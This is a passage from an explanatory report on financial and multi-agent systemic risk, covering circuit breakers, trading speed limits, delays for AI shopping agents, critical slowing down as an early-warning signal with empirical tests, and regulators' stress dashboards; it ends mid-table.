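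He also thought that adding warnings and safeguards tends to fail because each one makes the system more complex. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. An extra alarm can't cause that kind of physical damage, but it gives operators one more thing to interpret when they have the least time. Adding slack to the system gives them more time to respond, whatever has gone wrong.

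Collins notes in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* that loosening the coupling is one possible approach, but that Perrow "does not dwell deeply on this". Perrow wanted to ban the systems with the worst potential catastrophes, including nuclear power. For other systems, he thought people should keep making improvements and accept that accidents would still happen.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) make a fuller case for loosening in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that Perrow was too pessimistic and considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Air traffic control is safe, in their view, because its designers deliberately decoupled it. They divided the airspace into sectors, restricted how controllers hand aircraft between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. Designers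 don't have to predict every way a controller might err, just as shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting why a ship will sink.

Dulac and colleagues give much less support to automatic brakes. They rank protection systems, along with backups, among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. They would rather remove the hazard or simplify the design, and they include monitoring among the better methods. A market circuit breaker is a protection system. It is an extra part that does nothing until there is trouble, and it may then affect the other parts in unplanned ways. The engineering argument therefore favours slower and more divided systems over fast ones with automatic brakes.

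### A speed limit for trading

Haldane applied Perrow's two properties to share trading, which he thought had become both more complex and more tightly knit. By 2011 the fastest trades took about 10 microseconds, so a computer could in principle make 40,000 of them in the time it takes to blink. He said regulators could feasibly have stepped in to prevent the 1987 crash, but might not have had time to prevent the flash crash of 2010. During the flash crash, price quotes for more than 1,000 shares also reached traders up to 35 seconds late, so the prices they showed might no longer have been available.

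He considered two ways of imposing a pause. One was the circuit breaker, such as the automatic five-second halt in one futures market that had helped to stem the flash crash. The other was a *minimum resting period*, the shortest time an offer to buy or sell must stand before the trader can withdraw it. This rule would apply all the time, so it would work without anyone having to detect a problem first.

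The cost of slower trading falls mainly on ordinary days. *Market makers* are dealers who offer both to buy and to sell, and they earn the *spread*, the gap between their two prices. Haldane compares the spread to an insurance premium. A dealer who has to leave an offer standing for longer charges more because the price is more likely to move against the dealer in that time. In return, Haldane thought, the spread might vary less in a crisis.

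Suppose the spread on a share is 1p on 249 days of the trading year and 50p on the one day of panic. The average is

(249 × 1p + 50p) ÷ 250 ≈ 1.2p

If a resting rule held the spread at 1.5p every day, trading would cost about 25% more on average, but nobody who had to sell during the panic would pay 50p. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the panic harms people who aren't trading in it.

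*Minimum resting times and transaction-to-order ratios*, a study published by the UK government, warned that much of the existing research was outdated, theoretical or about markets outside Europe. Few researchers had data detailed enough to separate the effects of different kinds of algorithm. When Haldane spoke, neither the US nor Europe had adopted a minimum resting time. He didn't want to rely on slower trading alone. In the same speech, he recommended using trading data to look for early warnings, although he called the record of such indicators in economics and finance "mixed".

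### Removing the reward for speed

Another way to slow a market is to make extreme speed unprofitable. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) proposed *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them together at a single price. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive.

Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at $10.01 when news makes them worth $10.11. The dealer hurries to withdraw the offer, while ten fast traders hurry to accept it. On an ordinary exchange, the first message to arrive wins, even if only by a microsecond. If all eleven are equally fast, the dealer loses the race ten times out of eleven, and each time a trader makes $100. Each trader therefore has a reason to pay for a faster connection, and the dealer has a reason to widen the spread to cover the losses.

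In a batch auction, news in the middle of the interval leaves everyone time to react, and the dealer simply withdraws the offer. Even if the dealer forgets, the ten traders want 10,000 shares between them and only 1,000 are for sale. They have to outbid one another, which pushes the price close to $10.11, and most of the $100 goes to the dealer. A trader who is five microseconds faster than the dealer gains an advantage only if the news comes so late in the interval that the trader can react to it and the dealer can't. In an interval of 100,000 microseconds, the chance of that is

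5 ÷ 100,000 = 0.005%

or one in 20,000.

Holding batch auctions every tenth of a second removes most of the reward for being slightly faster. This could make markets calmer, but it would not by itself leave enough time for a person to intervene in a failure. If the two textbook sellers had completed one round of price changes per auction, their 52 rounds would have taken just over five seconds.

### Help that arrives without a meeting

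Banks and funds can also start a crisis by rushing to protect themselves, and a slow official response may add to the danger. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) estimates that AI could shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Trading agents react in seconds or less, and money leaves markets over minutes to hours, but the official response takes days to weeks. An AI that manages a bank's cash and expects no help in time has more reason to sell before others do.

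Danielsson and his colleague Andreas Uthemann have proposed central-bank facilities that pay out automatically when markets reach a preset level of stress. A small calculation shows why the promise alone might help. Suppose a bank holds bonds worth £100 million. If it sells at once it gets £95 million. If it waits, its bonds are still worth £100 million provided the other banks hold theirs, but only £70 million if they sell. When the chance that the others sell is *p*, waiting is worth, in millions,

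100 − 30*p*

This falls below 95 once *p* is above one in six, so a fairly weak suspicion is enough to make the bank sell. Suppose instead that the central bank will automatically buy the bonds for £90 million if the price falls that far. Waiting is then worth 100 − 10*p*, and the bank sells only if it thinks the others are more likely than not to sell. If most banks reason this way, the central bank may never have to buy anything.

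The promise has to be automatic to have this effect, because a bank with only an hour can't wait a weekend for officials to decide. But the promise can be expensive. If the price falls to £70 million anyway, the central bank has overpaid by £20 million for each such holding. Banks that count on the £90 million may also buy more of the bonds than they otherwise would, which makes the eventual rescue bigger.

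### Delays for AI agents

The closest equivalent for AI agents is in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department. The paper describes a market, such as energy or insurance, in which many people have agents that shop around for them. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a large number of agents switch to it at once. The supplier responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents, each doing what its owner wants, all move to the next cheapest supplier, which raises its price too.

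One remedy they list is a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. The delay would damp the cycle and give suppliers, regulators and other agents more time to respond. They also suggest cooling-off periods before a transaction becomes final, and limits on how fast each agent can act and how much it can spend.

The proposal for delays is brief and doesn't say how long they should be. The textbook sellers suggest a way to work it out. The alarm at $1,000 gave 20 rounds of warning, and the owner needed up to 1,510 minutes to respond, so each round would have to last at least

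1,510 ÷ 20 ≈ 76 minutes

If somebody watched the alarm constantly, the response would take 70 minutes, and a round of three and a half minutes would be long enough. Either delay would make most electronic share trading impossible but would hardly affect a household that changes its energy supplier once a year.

A badly designed delay could make the herd larger. Suppose agents decide on Monday to switch to a cheap supplier, but the switches take effect on Friday. If everyone can see the queue and agents can cancel, the agents have four days to notice the rush and change their minds. If the queue is hidden, the supplier's price won't change until Friday, and more agents will choose it all week.

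Dividing markets may work in cases where slowing them doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a flash crash among AI agents could spill over into the real economy if the boundary between the two is permeable enough, and that such a boundary may arise by accident. Limiting how much money agents can move across the boundary would serve much the same purpose as sectors in air traffic control, but it would also lose some of the benefit of having agents do business for people.

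### Escape routes and predictable triggers

A brake on one market can push activity into another. Haldane expected that trading halts might have to cover several exchanges, and even several continents, to avoid moving the fall in prices elsewhere. US authorities had by then extended their halts to all trading in certain shares and futures, wherever it took place. Such wide halts are harder to impose on AI agents on the open internet, where Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared services. They add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for ordering a wider halt.

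Traders and their software can also anticipate a trigger. Danielsson thinks known, fixed rules are unusually good targets for AI to optimise against. Reid and colleagues would therefore hide the conditions that trip a circuit breaker on a shared resource. But secrecy would defeat the purpose of the central-bank facility, because a bank will decide to wait only if it knows about the £90 million. A permanent delay avoids this problem because it has no trigger, but it slows the system every day.

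### Where the three positions part

Automatic brakes don't dispense with the other two approaches, since a circuit breaker needs both a live measurement and a threshold that somebody has set in advance. How far to rely on each approach depends on four questions of fact:

1. Do interaction failures give a measurable sign before they do serious harm? Monitoring depends on this being true fairly often. Permanent limits on speed would work even if it were never true.
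2. Have live indicators done better than stress tests in practice? Each can miss a failure that the other catches, and an indicator that signals constantly will catch everything while telling people very little.
3. When a useful signal comes, do people have time to act on it? If they usually have hours, the case for slowing everything down is weak. If they have seconds, even a perfect indicator is useful only when it is connected to an automatic response.
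4. Do automatic responses work against causes that nobody foresaw? A halt might stop any sudden fall in prices, whatever caused it. But if halts and delays work only against the failures that their designers had in mind, brakes depend on scenarios as much as sensors do.

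## Critical slowing down: the theory and the tests on real data

A *tipping point* is a threshold past which a system moves by itself to a different state. As some systems approach one, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is called *critical slowing down*. It is the best-studied of the generic warning signs that Battiston and colleagues hoped regulators could use, so it is a good place to start asking whether interaction failures produce a measurable sign before they do serious harm.

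### How slow recovery appears in data

A marble sits in a bowl on a shaky table. The shaking keeps knocking the marble away from the bottom, and the slope brings it back. If the bowl slowly flattens, the marble takes longer to return and wanders further. Someone who can see only the marble can still tell that the bowl is changing.

Let *x* be the system's distance from its resting point. Over a short time *dt*, it changes by

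*dx* = −λ*x dt* + σ *dW*

The first term pulls the system back, and λ is the recovery rate. The second term adds random disturbances of strength σ. Without new disturbances, a fraction e^(−λΔt) of the distance would be left after an interval Δt. The new disturbances have nothing to do with where the system was before, so this fraction is also the correlation between one measurement and the next:

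correlation = e^(−λΔt)

The variance is the average squared distance from the resting point. Disturbances add σ² to it per unit of time, and recovery removes 2λ times its current value. The two balance when

variance = σ² ÷ 2λ

With daily measurements, a fall in λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the correlation between consecutive measurements from e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 to e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90 and increases the variance tenfold.

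Most of the theory concerns a kind of tipping point called a *fold*, where a stable resting point meets an unstable one and both disappear. The simplest example is

*dx/dt* = μ − *x*²

where μ stands for some condition that changes slowly, such as the nutrients in a lake or the amount of borrowing in a market. While μ is positive, the system rests at *x* = √μ. If something pushes it away by a small amount *h*, the rate of change becomes

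μ − (√μ + *h*)² = −2√μ *h* − *h*²

For a small push, *h*² is negligible, so the recovery rate is λ = 2√μ, which falls to zero as μ does. Once μ is negative, there is no resting point and *x* diverges.

Because of the square root, most of the signal comes late. The table starts from μ = 0.25, with one measurement per unit of time.

| Share of the way to the tipping point | Recovery rate λ | Correlation | Variance compared with the start |
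|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10.0 |

If conditions change at a steady pace, an analyst can partly make up for this, because λ² = 4μ falls in a straight line. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that estimates λ² repeatedly and extends the line into the future. If λ² fell from 1 to 0.25 in 75 days, it would reach zero on day 100, giving the analyst 25 days' notice. In simulations of a simple fold, the method worked well close to the tipping point, but its accuracy dropped quickly for predictions further ahead, even though this was an ideal case.

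### Estimating the trend

Nobody can observe λ directly. An analyst usually takes a *rolling window*, such as the latest 100 daily prices, subtracts the longer-term trend and calculates the correlation between each day's value and the next day's. Repeating the calculation as the window moves forward one day at a time gives a series of estimates.

*Kendall's tau* measures how steadily the estimates rise. It compares every pair of them:

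τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) ÷ all pairs

For example, the estimates 0.37, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.60 form six pairs. Five rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for an unbroken fall to 1 for an unbroken rise.

A high τ can appear even when the system is not changing. Neighbouring 100-day windows share 99 days, so the estimates tend to drift up or down in long runs. Careful researchers therefore check how often artificial data with no tipping point produce a τ as high as the one they found.

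The method also needs a lot of data. The standard error of a correlation ρ estimated from *n* samples is roughly √((1 − ρ²) ÷ *n*). Halfway to the fold, the correlation has risen from 0.37 to 0.49. With 100 samples in each of two separate windows, that rise is only about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Making it two standard errors requires more than 400 samples in each window.

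Stock markets may not stay the same for that long. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, considered windows of fewer than 100 trading days too short for reliable estimates, but a record of more than 500 days (about two years) too long to capture local trends.

### Fast systems and fast changes

These sample sizes don't rule out using the method at machine speed, because a fast system also produces data quickly. The method needs conditions to drift slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover, whether that time is a millisecond or a year. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) states that the random disturbances must be much faster than the recovery, and the recovery much faster than the drift.

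The pricing programs from the textbook episode can show this with a small change. Suppose two programs both aim for a normal price, and each round of reactions multiplies any gap between the actual price and the normal one by *k*. If *k* is 0.5, a gap of £10 shrinks to £5 and then to £2.50, while random orders keep opening new gaps. The correlation between one round's gap and the next is then simply *k*. If the new gaps have variance *s*², the variance of the whole gap is

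*s*² ÷ (1 − *k*²)

As *k* creeps up from 0.5 to 0.95, this rises from about 1.3*s*² to 10.3*s*². Above 1, every gap grows and prices run away.

If a round takes a millisecond, 400 rounds take less than half a second. So if *k* rises over several months, as one firm after another starts trading with similar software, a monitor would have plenty of data and could detect the problem weeks ahead. But if an overnight software update raises *k* from 0.5 to 1.2, there is no gradual rise to observe, and prices become unstable as soon as the market opens. There was no gradual rise with the real textbook sellers either, because their *k* was 1.27 from the moment both programs were running.

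### Tipping without slowing down

In *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, a review of sudden changes in the Earth's climate and oceans, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that systems can also tip because of random disturbances or because conditions change too fast. Critical slowing down does not reliably warn of either kind of tipping.

A single shock can throw the marble out of the bowl even if the bowl is as deep as ever, with no earlier change in how the marble moves. Strong, constant shaking can eventually do the same. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, simulated jumps of this kind and found no consistent warning.

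One of their simulations resembles an interaction failure. Its traders buy or sell according to whether they are optimists or pessimists, and they copy one another's mood. The simulated market sometimes crashes when the mood turns, with no outside cause. Across 5,000 runs, neither the variance nor the correlation rose consistently before the crash. These indicators might therefore miss a crash caused by herding among AI agents, although the result comes from one model with fairly simple traders.

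The shaking can also become gradually stronger while the bowl stays the same. In the formulas, σ rises while λ stays constant. The variance rises, but the correlation does not change because it does not depend on σ. Comparing the two indicators can therefore help an analyst tell a system that is losing resilience from one that is being hit by bigger disturbances.

Finally, conditions may change too fast for the system to follow. If someone slides the bowl slowly across the table, the marble goes with it, but if they jerk the bowl away, the marble ends up on the table even though the bowl never became flatter. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of such systems in which variance and correlation rose both in the runs that tipped and in the runs that did not.

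They propose a different indicator, which measures how badly a fitted model that includes the changing outside conditions reproduces the system's behavior. In their simulations, which included a simplified model of Atlantic Ocean circulation, it separated the two groups of runs better. But the analyst must choose which outside conditions to include, so using the indicator requires some of the foresight that a generic signal was supposed to make unnecessary.

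A system can also slow down and then recover without tipping. Ashwin and colleagues simulated conditions that approached a fold and then reversed. Their method correctly detected the falling recovery rate, but it extrapolated the trend and predicted tipping that never happened. This was a false alarm, though a regulator might still have wanted to know how close the system came to tipping.

### Signals hidden in large systems

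The formulas above describe a system with one important variable. A market or a population of AI agents has thousands, and most of what an observer measures may be unrelated to the part that is about to fail.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen worked out what happens when a measurement mixes the failing part of a system with other, stable parts. The measurement's variance is the sum of the two contributions, and only the failing part's contribution grows. Suppose an alarm sounds when the variance is 50% above its starting value. If the measurement contains only the failing part, the alarm sounds 56% of the way to the fold. If 90% of the starting variance comes from stable parts, the failing part's own variance has to grow sixfold before the total rises by half, so the alarm sounds about 97% of the way there. The tipping point is the same in both cases, but the distance left after the alarm shrinks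 from 44% to about 3%.

The absence of a signal doesn't rule out an approaching transition. An analyst who ignores the stable parts will also underestimate how close the system is to tipping.

The lead time may also be short when one system sets off another. Ashwin and colleagues studied what they call an *accelerating cascade*, in which a slow system drives a faster one. If the fast system tips while the slow one is still in transition, the warning usually lasts only about as long as the slow system's transition. Suppose household debt builds up over ten years, house prices then fall over six months, and the fall sets off automatic selling that takes minutes. Someone who watches only the trading programs for slowing down would probably get a warning during the six months of falling prices, but not during the ten years of rising debt. Watching house prices might give earlier warning, but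 only to someone who had already thought of the connection between house prices and the selling.

Regulators can avoid the need for long records by measuring many parts of a system at once and looking at how much they differ. For example, a regulator might compare 50 banks on a single day instead of following one bank for 400 days. But banks differ even when no tipping point is near. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, showed that the expected variance across a network is the sum of a permanent part, which comes from differences between its members, and a fluctuating part. Only the fluctuating part grows without limit near a tipping point, and the permanent part may shrink.

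This can reverse the signal. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, simulated networks that tipped as the links between their members weakened. The weaker links made the members more alike, so the variance across the network fell as the danger grew. Masuda also found that skewness, which measures how lopsided the differences between members are, can rise or fall, although Battiston and colleagues had listed lopsided fluctuations among their generic warning signs.

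Bandara and colleagues fixed much of the problem with the variance by first subtracting each member's normal value. They tested this on 40 networks under ten sets of conditions, looking for a rise that became steeper before the tipping point. The corrected variance rose this way in at least 85% of the networks under eight of the ten sets, and in 60% under the worst. It still worked well when they left out up to 80% of the members, which could be very useful to a regulator with incomplete data.

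The correction requires measurements from a time when the system was far from tipping, and a regulator may not know when that was. The 85% was also calculated only from simulations that were approaching a tipping point, so it does not measure how often the alarm would sound in a safe network.

### Ten beehives

Guttal and colleagues mention that researchers have found these signals outside simulations, in past climate shifts and in experiments on living systems from microbes to lakes. Results from ordinary monitoring are less encouraging. In a 2016 study cited by Diks and colleagues, Gsell and others examined five well-documented sudden changes in fresh water and concluded that people need to know the mechanism in advance to monitor the indicators successfully.

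In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues ask separately whether a signal exists, whether realistic measurements could detect it, and whether detecting it would help predict which honeybee colonies will collapse.

They found good theoretical reasons to think a signal exists. In three mathematical models, a colony dies out once the death rate of its foraging bees passes a critical value, and the theory predicts slower recovery before that point. As the death rate rises, the healthy colony shrinks steadily to nothing, rather than disappearing while it is still large, as it would at a fold. This kind of transition also produces critical slowing down.

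Detecting the signal was much harder. The researchers simulated colonies at ten death rates, each closer to the critical value, and looked for a rising trend across them. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting significant trend, however often they sampled. More frequent samples don't help much when a colony takes weeks to recover from a disturbance, because readings an hour apart are nearly identical. A significant trend appeared only with about 1,600 days of data at each rate. An observer following one colony through all ten rates would need nearly 44 years, but real colonies with a parasite infestation can collapse within one or two.

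To test whether the signals would be useful, the researchers used 2018 records from ten hives in northern Italy. They had treated five against a parasitic mite and left five untreated at a site 4 km away. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. All five treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated ones collapsed.

The variance and correlation often rose in the untreated hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. The researchers scored each indicator by the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen collapsing colony as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would score 0.5.

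| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The best indicator was the plain average temperature, which needs no theory of tipping points, but even it performed poorly. The researchers chose the alarm threshold that best fitted their own data, which a beekeeper could not have done at the time. With daily averages, the alarm went off in two of the four colonies that collapsed and in all six that survived. With the more frequent readings, it went off in all ten colonies.

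Ten hives are too few to support firm conclusions, and temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's health, since in some hives it stayed steady while the number of bees fell. Proverbio and colleagues think an imperfect alert a month early might still be worth having. That seems reasonable if a beekeeper responds to an alert by inspecting the hive. But if treatment is cheap and safe enough to give to every hive that triggers an alert, the beekeeper could treat all ten without measuring anything.

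### Stock market crashes

In finance, the same tests give results that depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Diks and colleagues examined the months before four crises, using six series of daily data. The table gives Kendall's tau for the last 200 trading days before each crisis, with windows of 100 days. Critical slowing down should make both numbers positive. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the two rise and fall together.)

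| Crisis | Series | Correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday, 1987 | S&P 500 (US shares) | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Hang Seng (Hong Kong shares) | −0.29 | 0.78 |
| Dot-com crash, 2000 | Nasdaq (US technology shares) | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | TED spread (a measure of perceived credit risk) | 0.49 | −0.86 |
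| Financial crisis, 2008 | VIX (expected swings in US shares) | −0.60 | −0.74 |

After further checks, Diks and colleagues found statistical evidence of slowing down before the 1987 crash, but the results for the later crises were mixed or insignificant.

Guttal and colleagues examined three US and two European share indices, with 115 years of daily data for the Dow Jones index. They found no slowing down before any of the crashes they studied, including 1987, but variance rose before every major crash. They argue that disturbances grew stronger until one was large enough to cause a crash, without any prior loss of resilience in the market. They cannot tell from their analysis whether the disturbances came from outside or from traders reacting to one another.

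The disagreement between the two groups matters more than either result. For the S&P 500 in 1987, Diks and colleagues found slowing down and Guttal and colleagues did not. For 2008, one group found falling variability and the other found rising variance. The groups used different window lengths and ended their data at different dates. Both also counted backwards from the market's peak, which nobody could have identified at the time. A regulator in early 2008 would have had to choose a window without knowing when the crash was coming, and that choice could have determined whether the indicators gave a warning.

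The result also depends on how variability is defined. Guttal and colleagues found a strong rise in the variance of prices before the 2000 crash, after removing the long-term trend. The rise disappeared from both the Dow Jones and the S&P 500 when they measured the variance of daily returns, which is closer to what people in finance mean by volatility.

They did check their indicator against the years when nothing happened. Over the 115 years, the Dow Jones gave 16 strong signals:

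- Five came before the four major crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008.
- Four came before smaller crises, such as the panic of 1907 and the oil shock of 1973.
- Seven had no known crisis near them.

By this count the indicator missed none of the crises, but 44% of its signals were false alarms. One false alarm every 16 years or so seems tolerable. The lead time is a bigger problem because it varied from about two months before the 1973 oil shock to more than four years before the dot-com crash. An investor or regulator who acted on the December 1995 signal would have appeared to be wrong for most of the period before that crash. The researchers say that a signal does not forecast when a crash will happen.

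A few positive results come from outside the stock market. Tan and Cheong (2014), cited by Diks and colleagues, reported strong signs of slowing down in the US housing market around the subprime mortgage crisis. Guttal and colleagues question whether that result would hold under a wider range of settings. Still, a gradual loss of resilience is more plausible in housing than in the stock market, because house prices move slowly and mortgage debt built up over years.

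### The selection error

Many tests of early-warning signals take a system known to have collapsed and look for a signal in the data from before the collapse. For example, Diks and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Dakos and others that found rising correlation before climate shifts in eight ancient climate records. This is a sensible first test, since an indicator that fails it is probably useless, but passing it shows little about how well the indicator would predict a collapse.

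The simpler reason is that the test leaves out systems that did not collapse. An indicator that rises before eight out of ten collapses is worthless if it also rises in 80% of the systems that survive, and studying more collapses would not reveal the problem. The beehive data came close to this: variance often rose in the dying colonies, and only comparison with healthy colonies showed that it didn't distinguish the two.

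Studying only systems that collapsed can also create a false warning signal. Suppose 1,000 marbles sit in identical bowls that never become flatter, and random shaking throws ten of them out. A marble usually needs several pushes in the same direction to leave a deep bowl. Just before it leaves, it therefore tends to be further from the bottom and closer to where it was a moment earlier, which an analyst would measure as rising variance and rising correlation. Someone who kept only those ten records could conclude that the bowls had been getting flatter. The other 990 records would include many similar runs of pushes that ended before the marble reached the rim.

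Diks and colleagues compared the data with artificial series. This shows how often a trend would arise by chance in an assumed kind of system, but it does not replace examining real quiet periods. Guttal and colleagues did examine quiet periods, and the seven false alarms they found are more informative than the nine successes would have been alone. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how rare failures are and on the consequences of each alarm.

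The best protection against hindsight is to make a prediction before the outcome is known. Guttal and colleagues came close to doing so with data up to September 2015. They found strongly rising variability in the Nasdaq and in German shares, and suggested that a financial crisis could be coming if the rise continued for the next few months. No crash on the scale of 2008 followed. Their warning was conditional and had no date, so the lack of a crash barely counts against them, but for the same reason the indicator was not properly tested.

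### When failures announce themselves

A failure is likely to give this kind of warning when the system gradually loses its ability to recover from disturbances and somebody is measuring the part that is losing it. There must also be time to collect several hundred useful samples before the system fails. Power grids, where sensors take readings many times a second, may meet these conditions better than share prices do.

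Only some interaction failures will meet these conditions. A market that becomes less stable as more firms adopt similar agents might slow down for months before it fails. The market in the earlier example, where 20 funds' agents share an instruction to sell after a 5% fall, might not slow down first. An update that changes every agent overnight leaves no time to measure anything. The evidence from hives and stock markets suggests that even gradual failures may be hard to tell from ordinary bad weeks.

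People have some control over which kind they get. Suppose that the multiplier *k* in the earlier example is 1.2 times the share of trading that agents do. If the firms switch all their trading to agents at once, *k* jumps from 0 to 1.2 and the failure comes without warning. If they instead raise the share by five percentage points at a time and pause for 400 rounds at each step, the correlation will be about 0.90 when agents do 75% of the trading and 0.96 at 80%. The firms could stop there, one step before *k* passes 1. At a millisecond a round, each pause would need to last only 0.4 seconds, though people checking the results would probably want longer.

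## Systemic risk dashboards and how fresh their data are

Regulators who want to detect a gradual loss of resilience in the financial system have to start with existing measurements. The best known are in *systemic risk dashboards*, published sets of indicators that authorities use to judge the condition of the whole financial system. These dashboards are the closest thing to the bank of monitors that Haldane imagined, although many of their figures are months old.

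### A dashboard with 71 indicators

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, issues a dashboard every quarter. The 12 June edition (ESRB, 2026) has 71 numbered indicators in eight groups. They range from unemployment and house prices to insurers' profits and the reserves of central counterparties, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades.

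In a disclaimer at the front of the dashboard, the ESRB describes it as "not an early-warning system" and tells users not to draw mechanical conclusions from it. The ESRB has not verified the data on central counterparties, which come from the counterparties' own disclosures.

The ESRB published the June edition of its dashboard on 2 July, 20 days after the production date. The lag for the previous edition, in March, was 21 days. Even indicators based on daily market prices are therefore about three weeks old when the dashboard comes out, and nearly four months old by the time the next edition appears.

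### Measuring stress every day

The US Office of Financial Research (OFR), which Congress created after the 2008 crisis, publishes a faster measure, the Financial Stress Index. The OFR calculates it after each US trading day from 33 market variables, such as share valuations, currency volatility and the extra interest that weaker companies pay to borrow.

Monin (2017), in *The OFR Financial Stress Index*, explains the calculation. Each variable is first put on a common scale:

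*z* = (today's value − average so far) ÷ standard deviation so far

If weak companies usually pay 2 percentage points extra, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and today they pay 3, then *z* is 2. For variables that fall in a crisis, such as share prices, the sign is reversed. The index is a weighted average of the 33 results, so zero means normal stress. The weights come from a statistical model that estimates one common factor behind all the movements, and variables that follow it closely get more weight.

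Each day's value of the OFR's index uses only information available that day, and the OFR does not revise it later. But the OFR chose the index's variables after the 2008 crisis, so the values for that crisis still reflect hindsight about what went wrong.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has an index that pays more attention to whether markets are in trouble together, the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS). The newer euro-area version combines 15 indicators from the money, bond, share and currency markets. Each indicator is converted to a rank between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means more stress than in 90% of the past record. The index then averages the products of all pairs of ranks, weighted by how closely the two indicators have recently moved together:

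CISS = (1 ÷ *n*²) × the sum of *ρᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ* over every *i* and *j*

Here *n* is the number of indicators, *z* is a rank and *ρ* is the correlation between two indicators. Each indicator also forms a pair with itself, with a correlation of 1.

Suppose all 15 ranks are 0.9. If the indicators move independently, the CISS is 0.81 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.05. If every pair of indicators has a correlation of 0.5, the CISS is about 0.43, eight times as high, even though no market is in a worse state. Investors measure portfolio risk the same way, because shares that fall together are more dangerous than shares that fall at different times.

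*CISS of death*, the paper that introduces the daily version, treats these correlations as a measure of contagion and other links between markets. It also proposes a way to calculate how high the index could go by chance if there were no systemic stress. Of these measures, the CISS probably comes closest to detecting interaction between markets, but it can't distinguish markets that are reacting to one another from markets that are all reacting to the same outside event, such as a war.

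Both indices are coincident indicators of financial stress. Monin writes that the OFR's index measures stress "as it occurs". He tested it against the dates of major government interventions in markets and found that it identified them well. But officials tend to intervene once trouble is obvious, so this is stronger evidence that the index matches their judgment than that it would have alerted them. Monin also found that a rise in the index helped to predict falls in US economic activity, so it can give useful warning of a recession even if it rises too late to warn of a market panic.

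### Measuring what a crash would do

A stress index describes current market conditions. Other measures estimate the effects of a particular bad event. One of them, SRISK, developed by the economists Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle, estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe market crash, typically a 40% fall in share prices over six months.

Let *D* be the bank's debt and *W* the market value of its shares. The bank's past share prices suggest what fraction *L* of that value it would lose in the crash. If its shares should be worth at least a fraction *k* of its assets, usually 8%, the shortfall is

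SRISK = *k*[*D* + (1 − *L*)*W*] − (1 − *L*)*W* = *kD* − (1 − *k*)(1 − *L*)*W*

For a bank with £95 billion of debt, shares worth £10 billion and an expected loss of 60%, this gives

0.08 × 95 − 0.92 × 0.4 × 10 = £3.92 billion

The 40% fall is a stress scenario, so SRISK is in effect a very simple stress test that analysts can repeat whenever share prices change. It doesn't model who would sell to whom, and it captures any effect of banks on one another only through past share prices.

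The *credit-to-GDP gap*, which the BIS publishes, needs no crash scenario. It compares the debts of households and non-financial companies, as a share of the economy's yearly output, with their long-term trend:

gap = (credit ÷ GDP) − trend

The trend is the line that minimises

sum of (ratio − trend)² + 400,000 × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

The large multiplier heavily penalizes bends in the trend, so the trend follows only slow changes. To avoid hindsight, the BIS calculates each quarter's trend using only data up to that quarter.

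If credit is 174% of GDP and the trend is 168%, the gap is 6 percentage points. International guidance suggests that regulators start building the countercyclical buffer when the gap passes 2 points and raise it to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets by the time the gap reaches 10. A gap of 6 points would put the buffer at 1.25%. Few indicators are linked to a specific response in this way, although regulators can depart from the guidance.

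The credit-to-GDP gap can widen sharply in a recession that has already begun, because the ratio of credit to GDP rises when GDP falls. If GDP falls by 5% and the stock of credit stays the same, a ratio of 180% rises to about 189%. A long credit boom also raises the trend against which the gap is measured, which makes heavy borrowing look more normal.

| Measure | Frequency | Delay | Leads or coincides with stress |
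|---|---|---|---|
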